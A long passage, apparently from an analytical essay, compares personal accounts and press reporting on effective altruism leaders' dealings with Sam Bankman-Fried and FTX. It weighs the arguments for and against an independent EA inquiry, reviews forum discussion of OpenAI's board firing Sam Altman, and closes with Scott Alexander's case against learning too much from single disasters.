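But MacAskill had also vouched for Bankman-Fried when introducing him to Musk. According to text messages quoted by TIME, he called Bankman-Fried "my collaborator". When Musk asked, "You vouch for him?", MacAskill answered "Very much so!" and added that Bankman-Fried was very dedicated to making humanity's long-term future go well. MacAskill's reply to Buck is consistent with these messages, since Musk brought up vouching, but it omits the endorsement, which Buck had not asked about. A weakness of replying to other people's questions is that an author can fully answer a badly aimed question and still omit the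 main point.

MacAskill's text to Musk also resembles the mistake that Soares found in himself. When Musk asked him to vouch for Bankman-Fried as a business partner, MacAskill talked about Bankman-Fried's aims.

### What MacAskill heard about Alameda

The most serious conflict between any of these accounts and outside reporting is over the 2018 dispute. According to TIME, four Alameda executives met with Bankman-Fried that April, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he refused. He refused, and they left with about half of the firm's 30 employees. TIME's reporters saw a document the executives had prepared for the meeting, in which they accused him of misreporting numbers and wrote, "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". The reporters also spoke to seven people familiar with the matter and read emails between EA leaders.

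In 2023, MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, saying he did not want to undermine EV's investigation. A year later, he described a "management dispute" that he had heard about only afterwards.

| What TIME reported | What MacAskill said in 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least three people cautioned him about Bankman-Fried in 2018 and 2019 | He spoke to a number of people who were very unhappy with Bankman-Fried | Largely agreed |
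| People told him that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy and had lied | They called Bankman-Fried reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and too keen to double down | Unaddressed: his post does not say whether anyone mentioned lying |
| People told him about inappropriate relationships with subordinates | He had heard of one relationship with someone at Alameda, and nothing bad about it | Contradicted |
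| He "basically took Sam's side", according to Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer | He took no side, and was mainly in touch with people who had left | Contradicted |
| He "basically threatened" Mac Aulay, also according to Bouscal | The conversation was heated but, as he remembers it, about something else, and the other person does not think he meant to intimidate | Contradicted |
| He dismissed worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor", according to an email by someone who had raised them | His post does not mention this | Unaddressed |
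| He helped to conduct an internal CEA investigation in 2019 relating to Alameda | His post does not mention this | Unaddressed |
| CEA would not explain why Bankman-Fried left its board in 2019 | CEA was reforming the board, Bankman-Fried was busy and added little, and CEA now employed people who had fallen out with him | Answered |

The evidence about the alleged threat is thin on both sides. Bouscal was waiting with Mac Aulay at Stockholm airport during the phone call and spoke to her straight afterwards, but was not part of the call. MacAskill was reporting what the other person had told him years later. One commenter believed there had been an argument without a threat, but found it hard to accept that the argument had nothing to do with Bankman-Fried.

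The complaints about Bankman-Fried that MacAskill listed were all about competence or attitude to risk, and a commenter under *Personal reflections on FTX* asked him why he had left out the ethical warnings. Whether anyone told MacAskill that Bankman-Fried lied matters much more than those complaints. A person can reasonably decide that a bad manager has improved with practice, but it is harder to excuse working with someone whose former colleagues call him a liar.

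The two versions may be easier to reconcile than they look. TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay specifically raised concerns about Bankman-Fried's honesty, but a senior member of the community told the magazine that some leaders distrusted her because of internal politics during her time at CEA. MacAskill regarded one of Alameda's investors as the most reliable source on the dispute. This is only a guess, but he may have heard the accusation of lying, put it down to a personal quarrel, and mostly remembered what the investor told him, which would fit with the email about "rumor". MacAskill could settle the matter by saying whether anyone told him that Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

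MacAskill responded to the dispute by asking the investor whether Bankman-Fried should leave CEA's board, and the investor saw no need. He also showed a draft of his account to several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment in it, and they told him it was accurate. This supports his account of what those people said and did, though they could not confirm what Mac Aulay had told him.

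TIME acknowledged that none of the people who gave the warnings had pointed to a specific crime. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. Ben West had worked at Alameda for about three months in early 2018. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, he argued that people who left before FTX existed could not have had first-hand knowledge of its improper relationship with Alameda, and at most knew enough about Bankman-Fried's character to predict that something bad would happen.

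### Character or governance

MacAskill disagreed with Ord about why the fraud happened, and blamed hubris and a careless attitude to risk. He told Clearer Thinking that he had once half expected the trial to reveal a spreadsheet weighing the costs and benefits of fraud, but it revealed nothing like that. He thought stealing the deposits was a terrible bet by any standard, including a utilitarian one. He had also read Eugene Soltes's *Why They Do It*, a study of white-collar criminals, and learned that they rarely weigh costs and benefits this way. Many were successful and admired, and drifted into crime because nobody around them objected.

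He therefore put more weight on governance than on character. He thought people discussing Bankman-Fried's character in 2021 would have had mixed opinions, whereas anyone can check whether a company has a board. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, was not convinced that character mattered so much less. He suggested multiplying someone's character by their incentives, and thought people with certain traits might be five or ten times as likely to commit a fraud like this.

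MacAskill's lesson, that a missing board is a clear warning, is probably the more practical one, but it raises the question of whether he or Beckstead asked about FTX's board before they joined the foundation. *Personal reflections on FTX* does not cover this. A commenter on the post asked him about it, along with many other questions about what checks they had made in late 2021. Another reader found the number of questions off-putting and thought they demanded an unrealistic memory of old conversations. That is a fair worry about some of them, but someone advising a new foundation would probably remember whether he had looked into the company paying for it.

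MacAskill was more open about his conflicting roles. He wrote that his positions at EV and the Future Fund had made it much harder for him to defend EA after the collapse, and that he wished he had begun to leave EV's board as early as 2017 or 2018. He also reviewed every public statement he could find that he had made about Bankman-Fried, and wrote that he hated having helped Bankman-Fried's reputation at all.

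### Memory, legal risk and self-interest

All five men wrote after FTX had collapsed, and hindsight can distort memory. The best evidence of this comes from people who checked what they remembered. Soares remembered encouraging his friend to speak out. When he showed the friend a draft, the friend agreed, but added that in the same conversation Soares had argued that it was probably good for the world if Bankman-Fried had a lot of power. Soares had completely forgotten this argument, and the omission made him look better. A commenter on MacAskill's post remembered estimating in 2021 that FTX had a 10% yearly risk of collapsing without customers losing money. He then checked his records and found that he had predicted a 10% yearly risk that customers would lose money, which was a better forecast than the one he remembered.

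MacAskill made smaller errors on the podcast, such as dating the Alameda dispute to 2017, though he gave the right year in his post. The wrong date hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to trust the email that TIME saw over anyone's recollection of the same conversations.

Legal risk also limited what they could say. MacAskill said that talking about FTX, even in 2024, was like walking through a minefield. A commenter noted that in a lawsuit the questions would come from a hostile examiner, "not a sympathetic podcaster". The podcast interviews were fairly sympathetic. Greenberg, for example, asked about the alleged threat but moved on after one answer.

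The people who wrote these accounts also had an interest in how they looked. One commenter, who had spent 20 years at a multinational company, advised EA to present itself purely as a victim and avoid admitting that it should have done better. Another replied that outsiders would not believe such a denial without evidence. The admissions deserve more trust because they ran against this interest. Karnofsky gained nothing by revealing that he had had concerns, and Soares could more easily have left his draft unpublished. Claims that help the person making them, such as MacAskill's that he took no side, need support from someone else.

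### Why the warnings lost their force

Despite these faults, only personal accounts explain how the evidence looked to the person deciding. A lawyer can establish that MacAskill heard complaints in 2018, but a reader can't understand why he still went to work with Bankman-Fried without knowing what he thought of those complaints by late 2021.

MacAskill answered that the critics had seemed to be wrong. They had expected Alameda to fail, but it and FTX had made billions and attracted leading investment firms. Some of the critics had also changed their minds. People who had left Alameda, or had grievances against Bankman-Fried, were trading on FTX, accepting grants from the Future Fund or advising it. In a private document from March 2023, which MacAskill had permission to quote, one of them wrote of having "conceded epistemic defeat" by 2022. Saying anything more negative would have felt to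 that person like refusing to learn from having been wrong.

Several other accounts describe the same effect. Todd had treated wealth as a sign of competence. Karnofsky had been moving towards faster, less cautious grantmaking, partly because people at FTX seemed to be succeeding that way. But a business's success is poor evidence that its founder is honest, and dishonesty may have contributed to it.

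Money could also have affected what the critics did. A commenter under MacAskill's post called their return to FTX "completely meaningless" as evidence, because anyone who stayed away gave up grants and jobs. That is too strong, since people also kept their own savings on FTX and would hardly have done so if they had suspected theft. One of the first commenters on MacAskill's 2022 statement quoted a friend who traded crypto, who had said that August that Bankman-Fried "comes across a bit evil" but still lost most of his savings on FTX.

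MacAskill had one moment of doubt about the company. He told Clearer Thinking that in September 2022 he heard Bankman-Fried was trying to raise money from Saudi investors, which struck him as odd. He asked Nishad Singh, the FTX executive he knew best, whether anything was wrong. Singh, who later pleaded guilty to fraud, said no. MacAskill is still unsure how much Singh knew by then.

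## The dispute over a public investigation

MacAskill, Karnofsky and the others each chose which questions to answer, and where their accounts conflicted with press reports, nobody was responsible for finding out who was right. From the first days after the bankruptcy, some members of the movement had wanted an independent investigator to question all of them and publish the answers. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have commissioned or published such an inquiry. Its opponents had serious reasons, but most of these are much stronger objections to establishing who was to blame than to establishing how EA's organisations went wrong.

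### Who asked for an inquiry

Within days of the collapse, Tyrone-Jay Barugh, who had a Future Fund grant to study the legal needs of EA organisations, proposed an investigation in a post on the EA Forum. He wanted CEA, EV, Open Philanthropy and the research group Rethink Priorities to hire someone with no connection to EA to try to establish whether anyone senior had known about the fraud. Barugh didn't suspect anyone in particular, but he calculated that if each of the 100 most influential people in EA had an independent 0.1% chance of having known, there was nearly a 10% chance that at least one of them did. That figure is probably too high, because the chances weren't independent, since Bankman-Fried had the same reasons to keep the secret from all 100.

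One reader replied that how EA had let this happen mattered more than who had known, and Barugh soon agreed that his question was too narrow. The Mintz investigation answered the question of who had known, but Julia Wise (2023) noted in *Project on organizational reforms in EA* that, a year after the collapse, nobody seemed to be working on how EA had let it happen.

In *Why hasn't EA done an SBF investigation and postmortem?*, Bensinger asked whether anyone was being paid to find out if EA had mishandled Bankman-Fried. EA had run contests for the best criticism of itself, so it baffled him that nobody would pay even one investigator after the biggest disaster in its history. He did not want EA to make a show of guilt, since investors with their own money at stake had also missed the fraud.

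On 3 April 2024, Rebecca Kagan explained why she had left the EV US board in 2023. She wrote that some EA leaders had ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person, tied the community to FTX and then taken no interest in reforms or investigations. She thought CEA was a logical organization to host both an inquiry and a second project to clarify who, if anyone, leads EA.

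Kagan was better informed than anyone else who called for an inquiry. In January 2023 her board had three members, and because Beckstead was recused from anything to do with FTX, only she and one other member could decide matters involving it. But she named nobody and gave no examples, so readers could not check her charges without the inquiry she was asking for. She said that writing more would have had serious downsides for her and that she had not expected it to make a difference.

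*We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF*, published in July 2024, made the longest case for one. Its anonymous author thought it very unlikely that any EA leader knew of the fraud or should have foreseen it, and was asking about lesser mistakes.

### The argument for an inquiry

The anonymous author argued that nobody could tell reasonable conduct from mistakes, because the facts were scattered and incomplete and leaders' statements conflicted with credible press reports. The author also argued that an independent investigator could establish the facts while protecting the people who talked.

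The facts were scattered, which is a reason to compile them but not, by itself, to hold an inquiry. Robinson noticed that people who wanted an investigation often didn't know how much was already public, and he ended his review of EV with a list of several dozen forum posts about FTX. He left out comments and everything published elsewhere, so the list includes posts arguing about TIME's article but not the article itself.

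The conflicts with press reports are a better reason for an investigation, because no compilation can resolve them. MacAskill and TIME disagreed about what he heard in 2018. The anonymous author also cited a New Yorker report that in July 2022 someone warned a private Slack group of EA leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime. The poster added that his reputation was closely tied to EA's and might get "much, much worse". One member told the magazine that few people had responded, but could not imagine that the warning went unnoticed. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing it. According to the anonymous author, no leader had said publicly by July 2024 who read the warning or what they did about it.

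A rumour of an investigation proves nothing, and someone may have followed it up sensibly. But the members of the group know whether anyone did, so an investigator could find out with a few interviews.

The author also asked whether EV had followed the policy on checking donors that it wrote after an earlier cryptocurrency donor, Ben Delo, got into legal trouble. A commenter doubted that this policy would or should have flagged Bankman-Fried, but thought CEA should be following its stated procedures. Robinson's later review did not settle the question.

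Not everyone thought it important to separate reasonable conduct from mistakes. Michael_PJ, a forum user who commented under Kagan's post, thought the community already knew the broad picture: probably nobody was complicit, and various people had made bad calls or ignored useful rumours. He thought the people and organisations concerned should reflect on that, and everyone else could be warier of charming donors with few scruples.

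David Mathers, another commenter there, asked whether any leader had argued that Bankman-Fried might well be dodgy but was still worth backing in public, which he would consider a sign of bad leadership. Bensinger replied that everyone has some chance of turning out to be dodgy, so the judgment depends on how strong the evidence was. They could not settle this without knowing what the leaders had heard. Michael_PJ's broad picture is enough to decide how to treat the next big donor, but deciding whether to trust the people who dealt with Bankman-Fried requires more detail.

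### The reasons for not holding one

When Kagan posted, nobody was publicly arguing against an inquiry. Robinson, who had just begun a six-week break, replied that he wanted to wait until he could respond thoroughly. Bensinger tried to start the argument by writing a dialogue with an imagined opponent.

The opponent's best argument was that EA was showing outcome bias by singling out one case because it had made the news. The opponent said any general fault in how EA made decisions should also show up in ordinary cases, where people had less reason to hide things. Bensinger answered that some faults are easier to see when the stakes are high. For example, if people in EA tended to fudge the truth, they might rarely do so when they had little to lose.

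On 4 April Bensinger added what he had heard from someone involved in the early response to FTX. This person blamed lack of time and a series of practical obstacles:

- An investigator who started with little background would struggle to be thorough and fair, especially with a vague brief covering many organisations.
- Law firms were poorly suited to the kind of investigation that would help.
- Lawyers were telling people not to talk about FTX.
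- People had attended some of the relevant meetings on condition that they kept them confidential.
- A court might order the investigator to hand over what witnesses had said.
- Almost everyone who could have set up an inquiry was already overworked.

Bensinger's source thought that many leaders believed they knew what had happened and found it uninteresting, not that they were protecting their reputations. Habryka thought reputation did matter. In his view, leaders held any inquiry to an impossibly high standard because a bad one would embarrass them, and then concluded that it was too hard. Both explanations could be true of the same person.

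Ozzie Gooen, who had worked with Wise on reforms, gave similar reasons in a comment on Wise's summary. He wrote that many leaders were busy with AI and that a similar disaster was unlikely to happen soon, so preventing one did not seem urgent. Another commenter objected that people can always postpone important work that isn't urgent, and that memories would fade in the meantime.

Later that April a CEA employee gave Bensinger a further reason. The Charity Commission's inquiry was still open, and the Commission might misread a frank comment by someone at CEA and, in the worst case, take over EV UK. Jason, the forum user who had criticised how little EV published about Mintz, thought this could explain EV UK's caution but not a lack of action elsewhere. He also thought donors should stay well away from a charity that kept quiet out of fear of its regulator.

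These reasons explain well why there was no public inquiry in the first year. Nobody could have expected EV's staff to organise one in early 2023 while they were preparing for claims from FTX's creditors. But by October 2024 the trial, the settlement and the Commission's inquiry were over. When Robinson gave his own view that month, he relied mostly on objections that would apply at any time. He thought an investigator would find little that was new, that witnesses would insist on anonymity, that no investigator would satisfy both insiders and outsiders, and that the money had better uses.

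### Whether there was anything new to find

Robinson argued that courts, journalists and authors had already covered FTX so heavily that an investigator would need private information to add anything. This argument is convincing for the fraud, because Halperin (2023) had pointed to sworn testimony that only four people knew of it, and an investigator hired by EA was not going to find out more than a criminal trial did.

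But Kagan and the anonymous author were asking about EA, and prosecutors had no reason to show a jury what trustees in Oxford did with complaints from former Alameda staff. Journalists did look into that, and insiders told them more than EA's own organisations had published. EA leaders then disputed some of the reporting and ignored the rest. The reporting on Alameda and the Slack warning is the main reason an inquiry would have been useful, because it left EA with more questions to answer.

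Robinson's review is evidence that there was more to find. He knew from EV's finances, and disclosed, that some EV projects had spent money FTX had promised but not paid. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, an EV project, thanked him in the comments and said much of the detail was new to them.

Ben West, the former Alameda employee, expected an inquiry to be boring for another reason. He argued under Kagan's post that rumours are a poor way to detect fraud, and that nobody would trust a bank whose main defence was hoping executives heard gossip. He therefore thought it hardly mattered whether EA's rumour mill had worked well or badly in this case. Habryka replied that this was why he wanted an inquiry. He said EA's leaders were still relying on rumours, and he thought they would continue until somebody showed how that had failed. West answered that anyone who wanted a better system should design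 one directly.

West is right about fraud detection, since EA could have asked big donors for evidence of outside audits without learning anything more about 2018. Jason thought FTX's mixing of customers' money with its own would have alarmed a competent forensic accountant within days. But Mathers objected that "rumour" was a misleading word for former colleagues' accounts of serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. An organisation also needs to handle such reports properly when nobody has committed a crime, for example when deciding whether to put someone on its board.

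Robinson was probably right to doubt that an investigator could get the most damaging facts. At OpenAI, several important details came out only because Musk's lawyers could question people under oath. An investigator hired by EA would not have had that power.

### Getting people to talk

Robinson thought many people with useful information had legal or reputational reasons to keep it to themselves. They would want an investigator to promise anonymity and leave out details, but then the public could not check whether the investigation had been rigorous.

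The legal danger was real. The bankruptcy estate had sued Beckstead, and a court dismissed the case only in March 2024, as Jason noted under Kagan's post. He suggested that organisations could reduce the risk by releasing former trustees from duties of confidentiality, promising not to sue anyone for libel over statements about FTX, and paying witnesses' legal fees. A promise to pay the fees would also discourage weak lawsuits, because plaintiffs often count on defendants settling to avoid the cost. Jason would have seen such offers as mild evidence that an organisation had little to hide. Robinson said EV's rules no longer stopped anyone from sharing relevant information, which is a step towards what Jason proposed.

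Some witnesses were willing to talk, including Kagan, who had offered to speak to people individually. Another former EV trustee commented on the July 2024 post that they could answer several of its questions but worried about causing trouble for other people. They would rather have told an investigator, who could decide what was worth publishing. So an inquiry would have made talking easier for at least one person, though Robinson expected it to make talking harder for most witnesses.

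Others might have talked only if they expected their colleagues to. A commenter compared them to suspects in a prisoner's dilemma, who would do better if they all stayed silent but may each gain by being the one who talks. Private investigations usually get people to talk by applying pressure, such as an employer's threat to dismiss anyone who refuses to cooperate. In EA, only the main organisations and their funders could apply such pressure. Another commenter reported that a single team at Open Philanthropy had provided 80% of CEA's budget in 2023. But the inquiry would also have covered the conduct of both Open Philanthropy and CEA.

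### Choosing and paying an investigator

Robinson argued that sceptics would not trust an investigator from an established EA organisation, and that an outsider would not understand the community well enough to convince its members. He was partly right, but too pessimistic about outsiders. The Charity Commission, which has no ties to EA, identified weak points in EV UK's procedures. Robinson accepted those findings and cited the Commission when he defended EV's conduct.

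Owen Cotton-Barratt had suggested a way around the problem in the comments on Kagan's post. Someone would gather the facts and share them privately with several sensible people, some from EA and some from outside it, who would each publish an assessment. Readers could then compare these, and if insiders and outsiders agreed, it would be hard to attribute their conclusions to loyalty or ignorance. Robinson did not discuss this option.

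Cotton-Barratt thought a professional investigation could easily cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Robinson said that Mintz and related legal work had cost more than $750,000. He also said that $50,000 was less than 0.1% of the funding EV received in 2023, which implies that EV received more than $50 million. Spending another $750,000 on an investigation would therefore have used less than 1.5% of that year's funding, though donors had earmarked much of it for particular projects.

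A cheaper inquiry was also possible. One reader of Bensinger's post guessed that it would take about 100 interviews and a year of one person's work. Habryka, who had been urging people to hold an inquiry for about a year and a half, said he might offer his own organisation for the job if EA's institutions would cooperate. Although cost is a good reason not to hire another large law firm, it is a weak reason not to hold an inquiry at all.

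### Blame or a blameless postmortem

Robinson distinguished two possible aims for an inquiry. One was to restore trust by finding out who had known what and when, so that people could judge those individuals and perhaps limit their power. The other was to improve EA's practices through something like a "blameless postmortem", in which investigators ask how a system allowed a mistake to do harm rather than who was to blame. He gave aviation as an example. He doubted that an inquiry would achieve either aim, but his objections to an inquiry into blame are much stronger.

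| Robinson's objection | Against an inquiry into blame | Against a blameless postmortem |
|---|---|---|
| Little new to find | Partly right: who heard what is still disputed, but witnesses have reasons to hide it | Weak: the trial and the press had little reason to study EA's internal procedures |
| Witnesses would want anonymity | Strong: nobody can fairly judge a person on evidence they cannot see | Weak: investigators would leave names out anyway |
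| No investigator would satisfy everyone | Strong: an insider would be judging friends and funders | Moderate: knowledge of EA helps, and readers can judge a proposed reform on its merits |
| High cost | Strong: accusing someone requires careful proof | Moderate: investigators need to know what usually happened, not prove each person's part |

A postmortem would still have been difficult, because witnesses could fear that lawyers would get hold of the notes, and readers in a small community can often guess who an unnamed person is. Nobody in EA could provide the legal help that aviation investigators have in the United States, where they can subpoena evidence and federal law keeps their official conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. The risk of lawsuits fell once EV had settled with the bankruptcy estate, so a postmortem would have been easier to hold in late 2024 than at any time before.

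A report without names also would not have given Kagan or Mathers everything they wanted. Mathers thought leaders of large organisations who had behaved really badly should lose their positions, and such a report would not help with that. People calling for an inquiry often wanted it both to examine what individuals had done and to improve how EA worked. The anonymous author, for example, wanted to know who had seen the Slack warning and how EA could handle such warnings better. Asking one inquiry to do both made it easier for Robinson to reject the whole idea with arguments about blame.

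In a comment on Kagan's post in April 2024, another anonymous user described a small postmortem they had already tried. They divided Bankman-Fried's career into stages, starting with his decision to earn to give and ending with his time as a public face of EA. For each stage, they proposed asking what people in EA had done, how that could have contributed to the crime, how much it probably did, and what to change. The user thought the creation of the FTX Foundation and the Future Fund raised the biggest questions. The method was sensible and cost almost nothing, but one person could not make the fund's former staff answer those questions.

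Robinson preferred that people keep publishing their own reflections, as he was doing. Such reflections, including his and Soares's, were some of the best evidence available. But people who write voluntarily can leave out whatever they like, and Robinson's review does not mention the Slack warning.

In August 2024 Evan Gaensbauer, a community member for over a decade, announced under Kagan's post that he would begin his own investigation. He had plenty of time and no fear of retaliation, and he was in touch with people who had left EA and knew about events going back to 2018. He had also begun approaching possible funders, some outside the movement. He does not appear to have published any findings. The former trustee who would rather have spoken to an investigator had said in July that they would wait a little to see whether an inquiry began.

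## Forum discussion of the OpenAI crisis and its conflict with the FTX lessons

People in EA were still arguing over how to examine the movement's dealings with Bankman-Fried when OpenAI's board fired Altman. They discussed the firing at length on the EA Forum and LessWrong, mostly trying to work out why the board had acted. They paid less attention to whether the board had handled the firing badly, and the least to EA's own role.

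### Working out why the board fired Altman

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, posted *OpenAI Facts from a Weekend* on LessWrong on 20 November 2023, before anyone knew whether Altman would return. He listed the facts he considered established and warned readers not to pretend they knew more than they did.

Some of his readers speculated anyway. One pointed out that OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had built AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover such a system. This reader suggested that the directors might have fallen out over whether the next model qualified. Another gave a 5% chance that Sutskever, Altman and Brockman had staged the crisis to get rid of the outside directors. Someone else suspected that the board had wanted to merge with Anthropic all along. Shear had said that the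 board did not act over "any specific disagreement on safety", and several people argued that he would have left out "specific" if safety had played no part.

Nothing in the later testimony supports the theories about the licence, the staged crisis or the merger. The close reading of Shear is better supported, because Toner and McCauley both later linked their distrust of Altman to the board's oversight of safety.

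The pseudonymous writer gwern did the most to improve on these guesses, commenting whenever a newspaper published something new. After the New York Times reported on 21 November that Altman had clashed with Toner, gwern argued that this explained the firing. The directors had been unable to agree on new members, so removing Toner could have given Altman control of the appointments. In December TIME reported that senior leaders had brought complaints about Altman to the board, and gwern wondered whether Murati was one of them. This was a good guess, since much of Sutskever's memo turned out to have come from her.

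Gwern was less accurate about Sutskever. In Gwern's account, Sutskever turned on Altman only after seeing Slack messages that showed Altman had lied about Toner, but Sutskever later testified that he had wanted Altman out long before that. Forum users learned a lot about what had happened by comparing news reports, but much less about what the directors had been thinking.

Users of the first EA Forum thread, Larks's *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* (2023), had the same trouble. One of the most popular early comments shared a Reddit post by someone claiming to be close to the company. The user JWS twice retracted claims as the news changed, and John Halstead objected that people were reacting too strongly to almost no good information. JWS accepted this and stepped back from the discussion. But one of the retracted claims, that the board had been negotiating with Altman over his return, turned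 out to be true.

### The board's silence

Many people who thought the directors might have had good reasons still criticised how they acted, especially their failure to explain themselves. On LessWrong, one user compared them to someone who insists on installing fire sprinklers, sets them off, and then refuses to say where the fire is. The user titotal wrote in Larks's thread that the board had "taken a shot without any ammunition". Another LessWrong commenter noticed that opinion shifted in the board's favour each time a plausible explanation came out, so even a partial explanation from the directors would probably have helped.

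The board's defenders replied that a skilled manipulator leaves little evidence, so the directors might have recognised a pattern in Altman's behaviour without having any single example that would convince an outsider. Toner later gave a similar account of the board's reasons. Some also suggested that the four directors had different motives and couldn't agree on a shared explanation. Either account would explain why the board's first statement was vague, but not justify telling employees so little over the following days, when they were asking for evidence and threatening to leave.

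The best criticism came in March 2024, in the EA Forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors*. A commenter argued that boards usually stay quiet about a chief executive's departure because both sides have agreed to it and want to protect their reputations, but that a board that suddenly fires someone against their will needs to have its reasons ready. The commenter doubted that the directors were protecting a dangerous secret about AI, because they could have said they had one without revealing it. The commenter thought it more likely that they were out of their depth and following a lawyer's advice to keep quiet.

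Evidence from the 2026 trial strengthens this criticism. According to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley testified that after the firing, she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telling employees by phone that there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were right, employees were hearing Altman's version while the board gave them almost no information to counter it.

### What part EA had played

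A day after Altman's firing, a commenter in Larks's thread pointed out Toner's and McCauley's ties to EA. JWS warned that the movement could end up in a fight it hadn't noticed, in a part of the world that had been unusually friendly to it. One user welcomed the firing if the board had acted for safety reasons. Another, Fermi–Dirac Distribution, called that view "incredibly short-sighted" because Altman could easily start another company.

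Most early comments about EA concerned its reputation, and the press coverage gave reason to worry. By 20 November, Roberts (2023) had compared Sam Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried in Fortune, in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*. The news site Semafor blamed the movement's inexperience and insularity, and its journalists wrote that EAs "seem to be more effective on message boards than in boardrooms" (quoted in Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*).

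On 22 November Fermi–Dirac Distribution asked for a postmortem "from an EA perspective". Much of the discussion that followed was about whether the directors had represented EA. According to the post's original title, EAs were out of the board. Some readers found this tribal, and the author changed it after learning that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, had once said he liked EA. Others defended the old title as accurate and pointed out that Toner and McCauley also held positions in EA organisations, so their performance at OpenAI mattered there too. When one person wrote that "we at least were the good guys", another objected to the "we" because nobody knew whether the directors' views were typical of EA.

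Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, commented on Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023) on 2 December that EA had given Altman money and credibility in exchange for a board seat, mostly avoided criticising him, and then attacked him without warning. Wei Dai asked whether people in EA should now play politics harder or less, or whether they had been in a weak position and done about as well as anyone could expect.

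Gwern replied that the directors had been in a weak position. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, invited Open Philanthropy onto its board and designed a structure in which the board could fire him. The directors had no obvious reason to suspect that he wanted to take back power he had freely given away. In Gwern's account, Altman changed his mind once OpenAI became enormously valuable and hid the change, and there was not much the directors could have done. The answer had 117 karma, the forum's measure of net votes, and the question had 17.

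Gwern's reply explains well why the directors trusted Altman for so long, but it doesn't excuse everything they did afterwards, because they still had to choose how to use what little power they had. Wei Dai suggested that they could have asked early on why Altman wanted such a board, monitored him more closely, taken advice from experts in corporate politics, or pressed OpenAI to let its staff criticise it in public. EA could also have stayed off the board and criticised the company from outside. The commenter Ryan Carey disputed part of gwern's history. He thought Altman had never given directors worried about catastrophe anything near a majority, and that they got one only because two or three others left and Sutskever changed sides.

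Wei Dai also mentioned that after FTX collapsed, people inside OpenAI had discussed distancing the company from EA. According to a Wall Street Journal report that gwern quoted, concern about the association grew after Bankman-Fried's conviction, and some of it centred on Toner. If this concern was one of Altman's reasons for wanting her off the board, Bankman-Fried's fraud contributed to the crisis at OpenAI.

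Someone raised the question of responsibility again in March 2024, hoping that the lessons might still be useful at Anthropic. One person was not convinced that EA had done anything wrong. Another thought the answer depended on whether larger versions of existing AI systems will soon match human abilities. If so, the mistake was helping OpenAI in the first place, because that may have made human extinction more likely. If not, the mistake was letting EA become so closely identified with AI safety that a boardroom fight could damage all its other work.

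### Why there was no postmortem

Nobody in EA or AI safety appears to have commissioned or published a postmortem on the community's part in the OpenAI crisis, or even anything as thorough as Robinson's review of EV. The main reason is probably that the board did not act for EA. According to commenters in the March 2024 thread, Open Philanthropy had no formal claim to a board seat after Karnofsky left. EA organisations therefore had no decision of their own to review, and they lacked the documents to review the board's.

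Outsiders also had little information. Wei Dai complained that the people best placed to answer were choosing not to talk or had promised not to, and Toner and McCauley said little in public until May 2024. Many people were waiting for the independent investigation that Shear had promised, but OpenAI didn't publish a short summary of WilmerHale's findings until nearly four months after the crisis began. Anyone who accepted gwern's view that EA had never had much power would not have expected to learn much from a review.

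These are good reasons why nobody in EA reviewed the firing itself, but they don't apply to EA organisations' earlier decisions. Open Philanthropy could have examined its 2017 grant, what Karnofsky achieved as a director and how Toner came to follow him on the board without seeing any of OpenAI's files. Oliver Habryka had heard that Toner was meant to replace Karnofsky.

### Alexander's case for learning less

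In January 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many readers in both communities, argued that people usually learn too much from a single disaster. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he recommended estimating in advance how often each kind of disaster will happen. When a disaster fits those estimates, he argued, people should change their beliefs only slightly and probably shouldn't change their policies at all. His concern was how people predict and plan for future events, which is distinct from outcome bias, a distortion in how they judge past decisions.

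His main example was the possibility that Covid leaked from a laboratory. Suppose you think two theories are equally likely. On one, the chance of a lab leak causing a pandemic in any given decade is 33%, and on the other it is 10%. Your overall estimate is then the average, 21.5%.

Suppose you learn that a leak has happened. Imagine 1,000 decades, with each theory true in 500 of them. There would be 165 decades with a leak under the 33% theory and 50 under the 10% theory, so you should now be about 77% confident in the 33% theory (165 out of 215). Your estimate for the next decade becomes 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 28%. If there had been no leak, the same reasoning would have lowered it to about 20%. Someone who would ban dangerous virus research at 28% should probably ban it at 20% too, so it makes little practical difference whether this particular pandemic came from a laboratory.

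Alexander thought the United States had made the opposite mistake after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If it had planned for an enormous attack about once every 50 years, it could have kept the same policies. Instead, Americans were so surprised that they began to see terrorists everywhere, and the government invaded Iraq over plots that did not exist.

He made exceptions for events that you had thought nearly impossible and events that reveal a deeper flaw in how you understood the world, which should change your mind a lot. He also thought dramatic events could help people act together even when they learned nothing new. In his view, Hollywood insiders learned little from the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, but everyone who wanted change gained confidence that others would join them. Similarly, EV's boards had discussed reforms before FTX collapsed but made most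 of them afterwards.

### Opposite lessons

Alexander counted himself part of EA and admitted he was defensive about FTX. He complained that people had drilled one set of lessons into the movement after FTX, and that the opposite lessons then seemed to follow from the OpenAI crisis.

| Subject | Lesson people drew from FTX | Lesson people drew from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing a chief executive | Call out deception quickly, even without conclusive proof | Make no accusation without conclusive proof, or people will think you are ruining a reputation unfairly |
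| Boards | Companies need strong boards to control them | Boards that are too strong are dangerous and should be careful |
| Speaking publicly | Stay quiet until a good lawyer tells you to speak | Give your side at once, or everyone will turn against you |
| Principle and strategy | Do what is right instead of making clever calculations | Play corporate politics well, or you will lose at once |

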